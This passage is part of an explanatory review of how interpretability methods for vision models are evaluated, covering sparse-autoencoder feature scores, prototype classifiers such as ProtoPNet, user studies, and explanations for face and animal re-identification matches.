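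The researchers gave 21 people a similar task to see whether the score matches human understanding. Participants looked at five images with the activations marked as low, medium or high, wrote down what the feature responded to, and marked the squares of ten new images. They did this for two features, one for branches and one for water, in 25 minutes on average.

Most participants named branches and water, but they found the predictions much harder and often disagreed about them. The average correlation between their marks and the true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. The human figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers excluded five people whose explanations of both features were missing or very vague.

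Images that were easier for the language model also tended to be easier for people (correlation 0.62 over 14 images, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). An auditor would need the automatic score to rank features as people would, but the study can't show whether it does because it covered only two features.

### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues then computed several common scores for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. The autoencoders rebuilt the embeddings well in every case, but the average Autointerpretability Score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. That score didn't correlate strongly with any of the others.

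TopK autoencoders did worst, but this may not count against Colin and colleagues, who also used TopK but set it up very differently. Chiaburu and colleagues kept 20% of 12,288 features active, or nearly 2,500 at a time, while Colin and colleagues kept 38.

One of the scores that disagreed was the *Monosemanticity Score*, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced it and, according to Chiaburu and colleagues, checked it in an experiment with people. Chiaburu and colleagues compute it for a feature k as

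MS(k) = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ a_i a_l S_il, summed over all pairs with i ≠ l

Here n is the number of images, a_i is the feature's activation on image i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and S_il is the cosine similarity between images i and l, computed with a second vision model.

This version of the formula divides by the number of image pairs rather than by the total of the weights a_i a_l, so a feature that rarely responds gets a low score however alike its images are. In a collection of 1,000 images, a feature that responds fully to ten identical pictures and to nothing else scores 0.00009. If the average similarity in the collection is 0.1, a feature that responds fully to every image scores 0.1, more than a thousand times as much.

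The published results fit this account. The three types of autoencoder had about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their features active at a time. For all nine pairings of vision model and image collection, the Monosemanticity Score was highest for the type with the most active features and lowest for the type with the fewest. At least part of the disagreement between the scores may therefore come from how often features are active rather than how understandable they are.

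Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, and found that Monosemanticity Scores barely differed among the three. An auditor who relied on the score could mistake random directions for meaningful features.

### Accurate directions for the wrong property

Klotz and colleagues used image collections that people had already labeled, rather than asking people to interpret features. One collection had labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped belly or a yellow throat. For each attribute, they looked for the feature, or group of up to three features, that was active on the same images.

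The match is scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute) with recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Groups of features matched better than single features, as expected if autoencoders split concepts across several features. Even so, all the autoencoders did much worse than simple classifiers trained on the same embeddings with the human labels.

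Such a classifier also yields a direction, often called a *concept vector*, that separates images with a property from images without it. A direction can do this accurately without being the model's representation of the property. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, and that lawns appear in 450 of the dog photographs and 50 of the others. A direction that responds only to lawns identifies dogs with 90% accuracy and an F1 of 0.9. This concept vector for dogs is a false positive because it does not respond to dogs, and testing it on more photographs from the same collection would not reveal the error.

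Klotz and colleagues tested for this by editing images. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, while keeping the bird, pose and background the same. In a second set, they removed one kind of object from everyday scenes. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their measure, the TAPAScore, is

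TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

The features matched to an attribute form a group, which counts as 1 if any of them is active and 0 otherwise. Δ_add is the average change in this value for the attribute that the edit added, and Δ_rem is the average change for the attribute that it removed. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, the features for "spotted" switch on in 30 and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.25. If the features for "solid" switch on in 5 and off in 20, Δ_rem is −0.15 and the score is 0.40. A feature that responded only to the background would not change, so it would contribute nothing.

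Unlike the Monosemanticity Score, this measure dropped to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations. It also showed that a feature that matches the human labels better isn't always a better feature. With TopK autoencoders on the bird pictures, the match improved as the researchers added features, up to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, a better match did not go with a stronger response to edits either. Larger autoencoders offer more features to choose from, and some will fit the labels by coincidence or through a correlated property.

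In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11% of the edited bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted. The method is also limited to attributes that someone has annotated. The bird attributes do not include lawns, so a feature for lawns would either go unmatched or be mistaken for a feature for whichever birds stand on them.

Edited images can avoid the difficulty that led Colin and colleagues to score descriptions with CLIP. If a participant says that a feature responds to a dog's ears, a researcher can edit only the ears in the photograph and measure whether the activation falls. Neither group ran that test on participants' own descriptions.

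## Prototype classifiers: whether people see the same match

Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to an already trained model, and the autoencoder's features may describe that model badly. A *prototype classifier* has its explanation built in. It compares parts of a photograph with stored patches, called prototypes, and can show each part next to the patch it matched. A person may agree that the two match but see a similar shape where the model responds to colour, or may see no resemblance at all.

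### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, on which most later prototype classifiers build. They trained it on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and gave each species 10 prototypes. The model classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patch embeddings.
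2. For each of the 2,000 prototypes, the model computes the squared distance d² between the prototype's embedding and each of the 49 patch embeddings.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).
4. It keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so a prototype can match anywhere in the picture.
5. For each species, it multiplies the prototypes' scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is its answer.

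The small number ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives log(1.1 / 0.1001) = 2.40, and a squared distance of 2 gives log(3 / 2.0001) = 0.41. An exact match scores 9.21, so the score rises steeply only when two embeddings are very close.

Suppose there are two species, a sparrow and a woodpecker, with two prototypes each. The squared distances to the best matches are 0.1 and 2 for the sparrow's prototypes, and 2 and 2 for the woodpecker's. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the sparrow's total is 2.81 and the woodpecker's is 0.82. The model converts these totals into probabilities, which gives the sparrow 88%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding 1 to both would leave the 88% unchanged.

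In an example from the paper, ProtoPNet correctly identifies a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a head prototype with a score of 6.499, and its wing matches a wing prototype with a score of 4.392.

Training has three stages. In the first, the network and the prototypes learn together. Training penalises wrong answers, and it also pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and pushes the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The prototypes are still only lists of numbers, so the second stage gives each one a picture by replacing it with the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of the same species. The third stage adjusts the weights between prototypes and species, pushing the weights that link a prototype to other species towards zero. This makes the model rely less on reasoning such as "this is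 a sparrow because it is not a woodpecker".

To show a match to the user, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of values.

### The case for built-in comparisons

Chen and colleagues mainly argue that the model uses the comparisons it displays. Someone who makes a heatmap for an ordinary network has to reconstruct what the network did after the fact. With ProtoPNet, the 6.499 next to the woodpecker's head is one of the numbers the model added up to reach its answer. ProtoPNet lost little accuracy on birds. Depending on the underlying network, it scored between 3.5 percentage points below and about 3 points above the same network without prototypes.

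A survey of such models, *This looks like what?* (2025), gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful has to be checked.

Chen and colleagues found some prototypes that showed background. The training patches nearest to these prototypes usually came from several species, so a program could find and remove such prototypes. That check would miss a prototype showing open sea if only one species in the collection appeared over the sea.

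The model compares embeddings produced by an ordinary convolutional network, but the display shows the image patches they came from instead. The viewer has to guess which properties of the patches made their embeddings close.

### Matches that move or vanish

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that these displays explain a decision only if the model rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested this in both directions.

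The first experiment was a search for tiny changes to a photograph that would make a prototype match a different place. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, and the stomach match scored higher. The model still predicted the correct species.

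They then tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs with each of two networks. For each photograph, they took the five prototypes with the highest scores and counted a success if they could move at least one. They succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with one network and 93.0% with the other. Training on images with similar noise reduced these success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered the networks' accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

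Ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to fool a network, so these results are weak evidence of how often everyday matches are wrong. But they show that two embeddings can be close even when a person can't see any resemblance between the images.

In the second experiment, which didn't need an attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues randomly chose half of the 200 species and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEGs. This could happen by accident if, for example, photographs of different species came from different sources. The compression is hard to see, but it helped predict the species. After training, the researchers compared compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs.

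On compressed photographs, the matches looked sensible, with high scores for patches that a person would also find alike. On the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people, the scores dropped sharply and different prototypes came out on top. Accuracy fell as well:

| Network | Test photographs compressed as in training | All test photographs uncompressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
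| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

These averages understate the effect because half of the species had uncompressed photographs in both tests, so their accuracy can't have changed. The whole drop came from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

The experiment changed only the compression, so it shows that the model relied on compression. The display did not show this, because a patch showing a compressed bird's head just looks like a bird's head. Hoffmann and colleagues consider such flaws less serious for birds, where people can easily spot them, than for medical images. A head matched to a stomach is easy to spot, but the compression would be hard to spot on any subject.

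A simple remedy was to compress randomly chosen training photographs of all species. After the researchers did this, accuracy on the two versions of the test set differed by less than two points, and the scores became steadier, but not completely steady. However, a developer would have to suspect compression before trying this, and would find no reason to suspect it by looking at the prototypes.

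### Boxes that leave out part of the cause

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* that the box around a match may not contain what the model matched, a mismatch they call *spatial misalignment*. This can happen because a patch embedding comes from many layers of filters, and by the last layer it can depend on pixels far outside the patch. Users are likely to assume that the box contains whatever the model matched.

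To measure it, they take the prototype with the highest score on a photograph and draw the box around its match. Then they leave every pixel inside the box alone and search for changes outside it that lower the score. If the score depended only on the contents of the box, no such change could work. They measure the average relative drop as

PAC = E[(g(x) − g(x̄)) / g(x)]

where g(x) is the prototype's score on the original photograph and g(x̄) its score on the altered one. In one of their illustrations, the score falls by 75%. Another measure captures how far the box moves. It is one minus the area shared by the old and new boxes, divided by the area the two cover together. If two boxes of equal size overlap by half, the shared area is a third of the total and the measure is 0.67.

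The search tries to find the most damaging change, so the result is closer to a worst case than a typical one. A more typical change, such as replacing a lawn with sand, might lower the score much less.

Sacha and colleagues also propose a training method that reduces the problem. The model processes each training photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region blanked out, and the training penalises any difference between the two score maps. They also blank out or add noise to random rectangles in the training photographs. Both steps train the model to base a match on what lies inside the region.

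### Finding the property behind a match

Suppose the box is accurate and shows the head of a white pelican. The model may be matching the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to find out by altering photographs automatically, one property at a time:

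- Hue: they shift the colours, for example turning a blue bird purple.
- Saturation: they average the photograph with a greyscale copy of itself.
- Contrast: they average every pixel with the photograph's mean grey.
- Shape: they warp the photograph by shifting its pixels along a sine wave.
- Texture: they smooth away fine detail and keep the outlines.

A property's importance for one match is the drop in the similarity score when that property is changed, g − ĝ, where g is the score before the change and ĝ is the score after. If a blue bird scores 2.40 and the purple version scores 0.41 at the same place, hue has an importance of 1.99 for that match.

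A prototype also gets an overall score for each property. A plain average over all training photographs would be misleading, because most of them don't contain the part in question and their scores would hardly change. Nauta and colleagues therefore weight each photograph k by its original similarity to the prototype:

φ = Σ (g_k − ĝ_k) g_k / Σ g_k

If one photograph's score of 4 drops by 2 and another's score of 0.5 doesn't drop, the average drop is 1, or 1.78 when weighted by the original scores.

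Their example of a misleading prototype is a patch from a spotted catbird. The model matched it with a patch from another species, but the colours were so different that a person might see no resemblance. Someone who looked only at the prototype might expect the model to match green things. According to the importance scores, hue was unimportant and the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, which fits the dotted pattern in both patches.

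This test comes closest of these to measuring reliance on a property that people can name. The comparison between properties is less reliable, because the sizes of the changes are somewhat arbitrary. Averaging a photograph with its greyscale copy removes only part of its colour, so saturation could score low because the change was mild. Burgert and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared shape with texture. The changes also overlap, since smoothing away texture removes some fine contrast. And they affect the whole photograph, so a drop could partly reflect changes in the background outside the box.

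Nauta and colleagues suggest printing the scores next to each prototype. A user would then know that the catbird prototype doesn't depend on green, which the two patches alone can't show.

### Asking people about matches

The tests described so far measured only the model. In 2022, Kim, Meister and colleagues introduced HIVE, a framework for testing visual explanations on people, and applied it to ProtoPNet and to ProtoTree, a classifier that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. In the *agreement* task, participants see a prediction with its explanation, rate how similar each prototype looks to the region it matched, and say how confident they are that the prediction is right. In the *distinction* task, they see explanations for several possible answers and try to pick the correct one.

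HIVE mainly warns about confirmation bias, because explanations tended to make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. ProtoPNet's display may encourage this bias because it shows only the best matches for the predicted species, which are all evidence in its favour. A wrong species can also have a few good matches.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised parts of HIVE's design. HIVE asked for fine-grained ratings, which people may use differently. It showed ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include much more of a picture than the area that matched. It also used the correct species to judge the prototypes, although participants may not have known the birds.

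In their own study, on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, participants made choices instead of giving ratings, and the matched areas were marked with outlines that followed their shape instead of rectangles. The study tested six prototype classifiers and ACE, a method that finds recurring visual concepts but is not a classifier. The photographs showed birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. Participants had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers excluded those who failed hidden check questions.

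In the first experiment, participants saw two prototypes and chose the better one, or answered "both" or "none". A good prototype marked only a part that could identify the animal or car. In the second, they saw two pairs, each showing a prototype and the region it had matched. They chose the pair whose marked regions were more alike in concept, or answered "both" or "none". In the third, they saw the ten strongest matches for a photograph and predicted the model's answer. The figures are percentages.

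| Method | Prototype judged good | Prototype and matched region judged alike | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |

People found most of the prototypes reasonable, but for every method they accepted fewer than half of the matches. The contrast was clearest for ProtoTree, where people judged nearly 90% of the prototypes good but only 35% of the matches. An auditor who checks a model's prototypes but not their matches could therefore be far too optimistic.

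The 40% for ProtoPNet depends on the matches it was compared with as well as on how many of its own look right. Participants judged each match next to another one, so a passable match could lose to a better one even though they could answer "both". The differences between the best methods are also too small to rank them. If the methods appeared about equally often, each percentage is based on about 570 judgements, and the 2.6-point gap between TesNet and ProtoPNet could easily be due to chance.

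Participants could get the high scores for predicting the model's answer (forward simulation) without studying the pictures. Each of the ten matches came with a confidence value and a number for the species or car model, and the instructions told participants to look at these numbers. Someone who chose the species or car model with the most and strongest matches would usually be right. The researchers had also kept only photographs for which the ten strongest matches reproduced the model's decision. ProtoPool did badly because each of its prototypes belongs to several classes, which makes it harder to count the matches for each class. Only 12% of its decisions on birds stayed the same when it was limited to ten prototypes.

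A person can predict ProtoPNet's answer almost perfectly while disagreeing with most of its matches. Knowing how the scores add up is useful, but a person can know this without knowing what produced them.

### Why a good classifier can have bad matches

Davoodi and colleagues came across one explanation while preparing the study. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with only one prototype for each of the seven groups of animals, and these prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. The model classifies a photograph correctly if it is closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if it is not close to any of them. In the sparrow and woodpecker example, the answer depended only on the difference between the totals, so the model would still choose the sparrow if all the sparrow's matches were poor and the woodpecker's were worse.

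People who see a match on the screen will tend to think the two patches are alike, but a weak match in the model may only mean that the other classes fit even less well.

Agreement about matches would not show what the model relies on either. In Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment, a participant shown the compressed photographs would probably have accepted many of the matches, because both patches showed the same part of a similar bird. Davoodi and colleagues' second experiment therefore tests visual consistency, not what the model relies on.

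### Splitting prototypes

Some matches look wrong because a prototype responds to more than one thing, such as heads in some photographs and wings in others. If a user reports that such a prototype is confusing, YoursProtoP, a method from 2025, can split it into separate prototypes that are easier to recognise.

Splitting prototypes addresses inconsistency that people can see. If a prototype always matches heads but depends on image compression, a user will find nothing to split. Nor will they if it matches some heads by colour and others by texture, unless they notice a pattern in the photographs. Removing spurious prototypes by hand is similarly limited, because the user must first recognise that they are spurious.

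### DisParQ and the choice among four regions

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns prototypes, also called concepts, without class labels. It leaves DINOv2's embeddings unchanged and learns a dictionary of 1,024 prototypes. For each photograph, it selects at most 16 of them and assigns every location to the selected prototype with the nearest embedding. This divides the photograph into non-overlapping regions such as head, wing and tail.

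A "wheel" prototype alone can't distinguish one type of wheel from another, so DisParQ adds an *attribute* to each region, a short code for how the region's average embedding differs from the prototype. A small network reconstructs DINOv2's embedding of the whole image from the prototypes, their locations and the attributes. A simple classifier trained on the reconstruction gets 83.2% of ImageNet photographs right, compared with 83.4% for the original embedding.

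The user study compared DisParQ with two other methods, PIP-Net and CFM. PIP-Net is a prototype classifier from 2023 that learns its prototypes before training on class labels. CFM uses a model trained on images and text to find and name concepts. The 120 participants each answered 42 questions about photographs of birds, cars and a wider range of objects from a collection called PartImageNet. The researchers hid from participants which method each prototype came from.

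In half of the questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how consistently a prototype's example patches showed the same visual feature. In the other half, they saw the example patches and a new photograph with four lettered regions, all of them identified by the model. They had to choose the region that the prototype corresponded to, or "none of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model itself located the prototype. The percentages of correct choices were:

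| Method | All | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

Guessing among the four regions would give 25%, or 20% if participants also guessed "none of the above". Participants did much better than that with all three methods. DisParQ's overall lead over each of the others was statistically significant, although its result on birds was almost the same as PIP-Net's.

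The study is smaller than its number of participants suggests. The questionnaire had three versions, each with seven prototypes per method for this task, so each method's score is based on 21 prototypes, with 40 people judging each one. The significance tests account for differences between participants, but not for chance in which prototypes the researchers drew. A lead of nine percentage points over 21 prototypes is equivalent to about two prototypes changing from always wrong to always right. The study is good evidence that people can locate many of DisParQ's prototypes, but weaker evidence that they would do better with DisParQ than with PIP-Net on a new selection of prototypes.

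DisParQ also got the highest consistency ratings overall, but the ratings didn't always match the results for choosing regions. On PartImageNet, participants rated all three methods similarly low, yet DisParQ had its largest lead over PIP-Net in the choice of regions. People can apparently find a prototype in a new picture even when it looks inconsistent to them.

Choosing a region also tests only recognition and visual consistency. Like a click in Colin and colleagues' pointing task, the choice shows where the model found a match but not which property it matched. A participant can correctly pick a bird's head without knowing whether the model used its outline or its colour.

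Pardyl and colleagues separately test how much the model relies on each prototype, without participants. They remove one prototype from the description of a photograph, reconstruct the embedding from the rest and measure how much the predicted class's score drops. In their examples, the four most important prototypes account for 56% to 100% of the sum of these drops. A user can learn from this that a classification depended on the region labelled as the head.

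But removing the head also removes its attribute, and without attributes, accuracy falls by 12.2 percentage points. Attributes also preserve differences between classes, since examples of the same prototype tend to group by the class of the photograph they came from. So when two species share a "head" prototype, part of what separates them is in the attribute, which the region on the screen doesn't show. The attribute could describe the plumage, or something about the surroundings that DINOv2 had already mixed into the embeddings. Pardyl and colleagues warn that visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations.

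## Face and animal matching: explaining why two images match

A prototype classifier names a class by comparing parts of a photograph with stored patches. Other systems compare images without assigning a class. Face-verification software scores two portraits to decide whether they show the same person, and ecologists use similar scores to identify which known giraffe appears in a new photograph. Anyone checking a match has to work out which shared property produced the score.

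A heatmap made for one photograph can't explain why that photograph matches another, because the parts that matter depend on the other photograph. For example, a striped shirt may match one garment by its stripes and another by its sleeves.

### Splitting a similarity score into parts

Cosine similarity is a sum, so one can write it as a list of parts, one for each number in the embeddings:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_k b_k / (|a| |b|)

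Suppose a model describes each shirt by three numbers, for stripes, collar and long sleeves. Shirt A is (2, 1, 2), shirt B is (2, 2, 1) and shirt C is (1, 2, 2). Each vector has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so each feature's part of the cosine similarity between two shirts is the product of their values for that feature, divided by 9.

| Pair | Stripes | Collar | Long sleeves | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
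| A and B | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| A and C | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Shirt A has the same score with each of the other two shirts, but stripes contribute most to one score and long sleeves to the other.

A feature's contribution to a score can differ from how much the score falls when that feature is removed. Stripes contributed 0.44 to the score for A and B, but setting stripes to zero in both lowers the score only from 0.89 to 0.80, because both lists also become shorter. Setting stripes to zero in A alone lowers the score to 0.60. An auditor who wants to know how much the score relies on stripes has to compute the altered score.

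The individual numbers in a real embedding have no names. The split is also somewhat arbitrary, because rotating all embeddings together changes every part but leaves every score the same. *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, a 2026 conference paper by Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues, therefore uses a sparse autoencoder to turn DINOv3's embeddings of clothing photographs into concept activations. Its score, CSIM, is then the cosine similarity of the two images' lists of activations, u_x and u_y.

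They suggest explaining a score by looking at which activations differ in value or rank between the images. Looking at the products in the table would be another way to explain it.

However, CSIM is a new score rather than a breakdown of DINOv3's own. The autoencoder rebuilds an embedding by adding up concept directions v, so the dot product of two rebuilt embeddings is Σ_j Σ_k u_xj u_yk (v_j · v_k). CSIM leaves out the terms in this sum that multiply different concepts, such as stripes in one image and collars in the other, although these terms vanish only if the concepts' directions are at right angles.

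Users can also give each concept a weight. With all 100 concepts active, long-sleeved and short-sleeved clothes had an average similarity of 0.50. Switching off the sleeve concepts raised it to 0.59, and keeping only those concepts lowered it to 0.09. This confirms that the weights work, but it is weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly, because the researchers chose the test images by how strongly they activated those same concepts.

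Roberts and colleagues' edits to whole images are more informative about what the model relies on. A photograph turned grey had a CSIM of 0.997 with the original, and one with inverted colours had a CSIM of 0.956. The researchers had counted both edits as serious changes, and they attribute the high scores to DINOv3's embeddings. A user who sees two red dresses matched might think they matched because of their colour, which apparently has little influence here. The researchers leave a user study to future work.

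### A heatmap and an attribute

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues had already run such a study on an earlier method, SANE, in *Why do These Match?* (2019). They point out that a heatmap is of little use when the picture shows only a necklace. If the necklace matches a ring because both are golden, the user needs the word "golden", so SANE provides an attribute along with the heatmap.

A program makes the heatmap by covering parts of one image, keeping the other image fixed and recording how the score changes. Covering parts of both images can give contradictory results. For example, if two garments match because both have a special button, hiding one button lowers the score, but hiding both can raise it again.

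SANE then ranks the possible attributes by

e = φ₁ â + φ₂ cos(m, n) + φ₃ TCAV

Here â is a classifier's confidence that the image has the attribute, m is the heatmap for the match, n is a map of where the attribute appears, and the φs are weights. TCAV, the concept score that was misleading in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, measures how much an attribute matters to the model overall, so it is the same for every pair of images.

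In the user study, 59 people saw an image A and guessed whether a model had rated B or C as the better match. One model judged whether clothes go together, and the other compared animals. The study had seven versions, with different explanations. The table gives the results for five of them as percentages.

| Explanation | Clothes: correct | Clothes: found it helpful | Animals: correct | Animals: found it helpful |
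|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | – | 42.0 | – |
| Random heatmaps | 66.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Heatmaps | 56.7 | 100.0 | 53.8 | 87.5 |
| SANE attributes | 68.9 | 66.7 | 61.3 | 87.5 |
| Heatmaps and SANE attributes | 70.0 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 62.5 |

On clothes, everyone who saw real heatmaps found them helpful, but this group did worse than the group that saw no explanation. Plummer and colleagues suspect that people misunderstood why the regions were highlighted. Each version averaged only about eight participants, so both this drop and SANE's three-point gain on clothes could easily be due to chance. Still, the study gives no reason to rely on users' reports that an explanation helped instead of measuring whether they understood the model.

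### Faces with one altered part

Plummer and colleagues could check people's guesses against the model's ranking, but they had no independent record of why the model ranked the images that way. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) created a test called the inpainting game, which uses face comparisons in which the region responsible is known.

They took 561 photographs of 95 people, erased one of eight facial regions at a time, such as the nose or the eyebrows, and had an image generator fill the gap. From these they built 3,648 triplets, each with a *probe* (the photograph to identify), a *mate* (another photograph of the same person) and a *nonmate* (the mate with one region replaced). If a network matches the probe more closely to the mate than to the nonmate, the replaced region must be the reason, because the mate and nonmate are otherwise identical.

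The researchers used a triplet only if the network being tested treated the altered face as a different person. For one network, a ResNet-101, this left 543 triplets, or 15%. Although the edits replaced a whole facial feature, most were too slight for the network to treat the face as a different person.

A program scores a heatmap by swapping the probe pixels that the heatmap marks for pixels from an altered version of the probe. The heatmap succeeds if the network then matches the blended face to the nonmate. When heatmaps could mark at most 1% of the pixels outside the replaced region, the researchers' best method for ResNet-101, DISE, succeeded on 43.8% of triplets, compared with 13.2% for an established method, contrastive excitation backprop. At a limit of 5%, the figures were 81.6% and 45.4%. Different heatmap methods could therefore give an examiner quite different accounts of the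 same match.

The game tests heatmaps and not people, and its answers are regions rather than properties.

Williford and colleagues also made heatmaps for unaltered faces. These mainly highlighted the eyes, nose, brow and mouth, with no evidence that the networks used moles or scars, which forensic examiners are trained to compare. An examiner who confirms a match by a shared scar may have a good reason to accept it, but the network probably listed the candidate because of other features.

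### Explanations by a writer who knew the answer

A written explanation can name a property when a heatmap would show only its location. *VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to compare two faces and explain in a paragraph whether they show the same person. The model passes embeddings from a face-recognition network to GPT-2, a small language model.

Another model, Llama, wrote the training explanations. It first described each face separately. The researchers then paired faces at random, labelled each pair as a match or not, and had Llama, which had access to the label, combine the two descriptions into an explanation. Hannan and colleagues report that human annotators later verified the texts.

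The published examples show how much the label can shape an explanation. Llama's explanation for one matching pair attributes a difference in hair texture and a small variation in eye colour to lighting or grooming. Its explanation for a pair that doesn't match lists differences in eye colour and hair as evidence of two people. Both explanations may be right, but a writer who already knows the answer can dismiss a difference in one pair and treat it as evidence in another, without showing how anyone could have decided from the faces alone.

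A model trained on these texts learns what a plausible justification sounds like. The evaluation also rewards plausible-sounding justifications, since it measures how closely VerLM's output resembles Llama's in wording and meaning. VerLM scored 0.904 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, and a simpler version scored 0.888. Neither score measures whether the stated reason affected the decision. Hannan and colleagues list human evaluation of usefulness and faithfulness as future work.

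Williford and colleagues' altered faces would allow a direct test of VerLM's explanations. If VerLM attributes a mismatch to the eyebrows, one could restore the original eyebrows and see whether it still reports a mismatch.

### Giraffes and the lines between their spots

Animal *re-identification* means recognising an individual animal rather than its species. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals live in an area. A wrong match distorts the estimate, so a person often checks the candidate matches that software proposes.

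Older programs such as HotSpotter compare small patches around distinctive points. They can draw lines between matching points, so a biologist can check whether the same spots appear in the same arrangement. Deep models are more accurate and handle large databases better, but return only a similarity score. In *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability*, Shrack, Haucke and colleagues (2025) interviewed three giraffe experts and found that losing the lines had made verification harder and slower. Experts often review five to twenty candidates for each new photograph.

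Their method, PAIR-X, draws similar lines for a deep model without retraining it:

1. It runs both photographs through the model as far as a middle layer, which gives a list of activations for each location in a coarse grid.
2. It pairs a location in one photograph with a location in the other if each is the other's closest match.
3. It estimates how much each location contributed to the final cosine similarity, using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a score backwards through a network and divides it among the units.
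4. It multiplies the relevance of the two locations in each pair and keeps the pairs with the highest products, 20 in the published pictures.
5. It traces each of the top pairs back to the pixels and gives each pair its own colour.

A line's score is the product of the relevance values at its two ends, so it scores high only if both ends are relevant. Two locations with relevance 0.3 and 0.2 score 0.06, while a pair with 0.5 and 0.01 scores 0.005.

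The lines PAIR-X draws are still a reconstruction, because the model turns each photograph into an embedding separately and never pairs a spot on one giraffe with a spot on the other. PAIR-X does the pairing itself. Its lines show that two similar-looking locations both contributed to the score, which is more than a heatmap shows.

Shrack and colleagues tested PAIR-X on 34 collections of animal photographs and one of Oxford buildings. To approximate how plausible a picture would look to a user, they first estimated, with separate software, how one photograph maps onto the other. They then measured how far PAIR-X's matches missed:

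S = |M| / Σ ‖p₁′ − p₂‖

M is the set of matches, p₁′ is where a point from the first photograph should land in the second, and p₂ is where PAIR-X put it. An average miss of 10 units gives a value of 0.1, and one of 50 units gives 0.02. The calculation includes matches PAIR-X later discards as irrelevant, so it is only a rough guide to the picture a user sees.

They then compared correct and incorrect pairs to which the model had given similar scores. In 29 of the 35 collections, the correct pairs tended to have more plausible matches. The separation was 0.57 for one giraffe collection and −0.01 for dog faces. PAIR-X readily draws convincing lines between the eyes and noses of two different dogs, especially dogs of the same breed. People may recognise a dog by the spacing of its features, which isn't located at any one point. The method also gets worse as the difference in pose grows.

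The giraffe result is useful for deciding whether two photographs show the same animal, but it complicates the question of what the model matched on. If two pairs have the same model score but the spots line up in only one, the alignment that persuades the user did not raise the score. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the picture has become more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

PAIR-X can still reveal some of the ways a model relies on the wrong features. In bird photographs, its lines showed that the background had contributed to the match, like the lawn behind the dogs.

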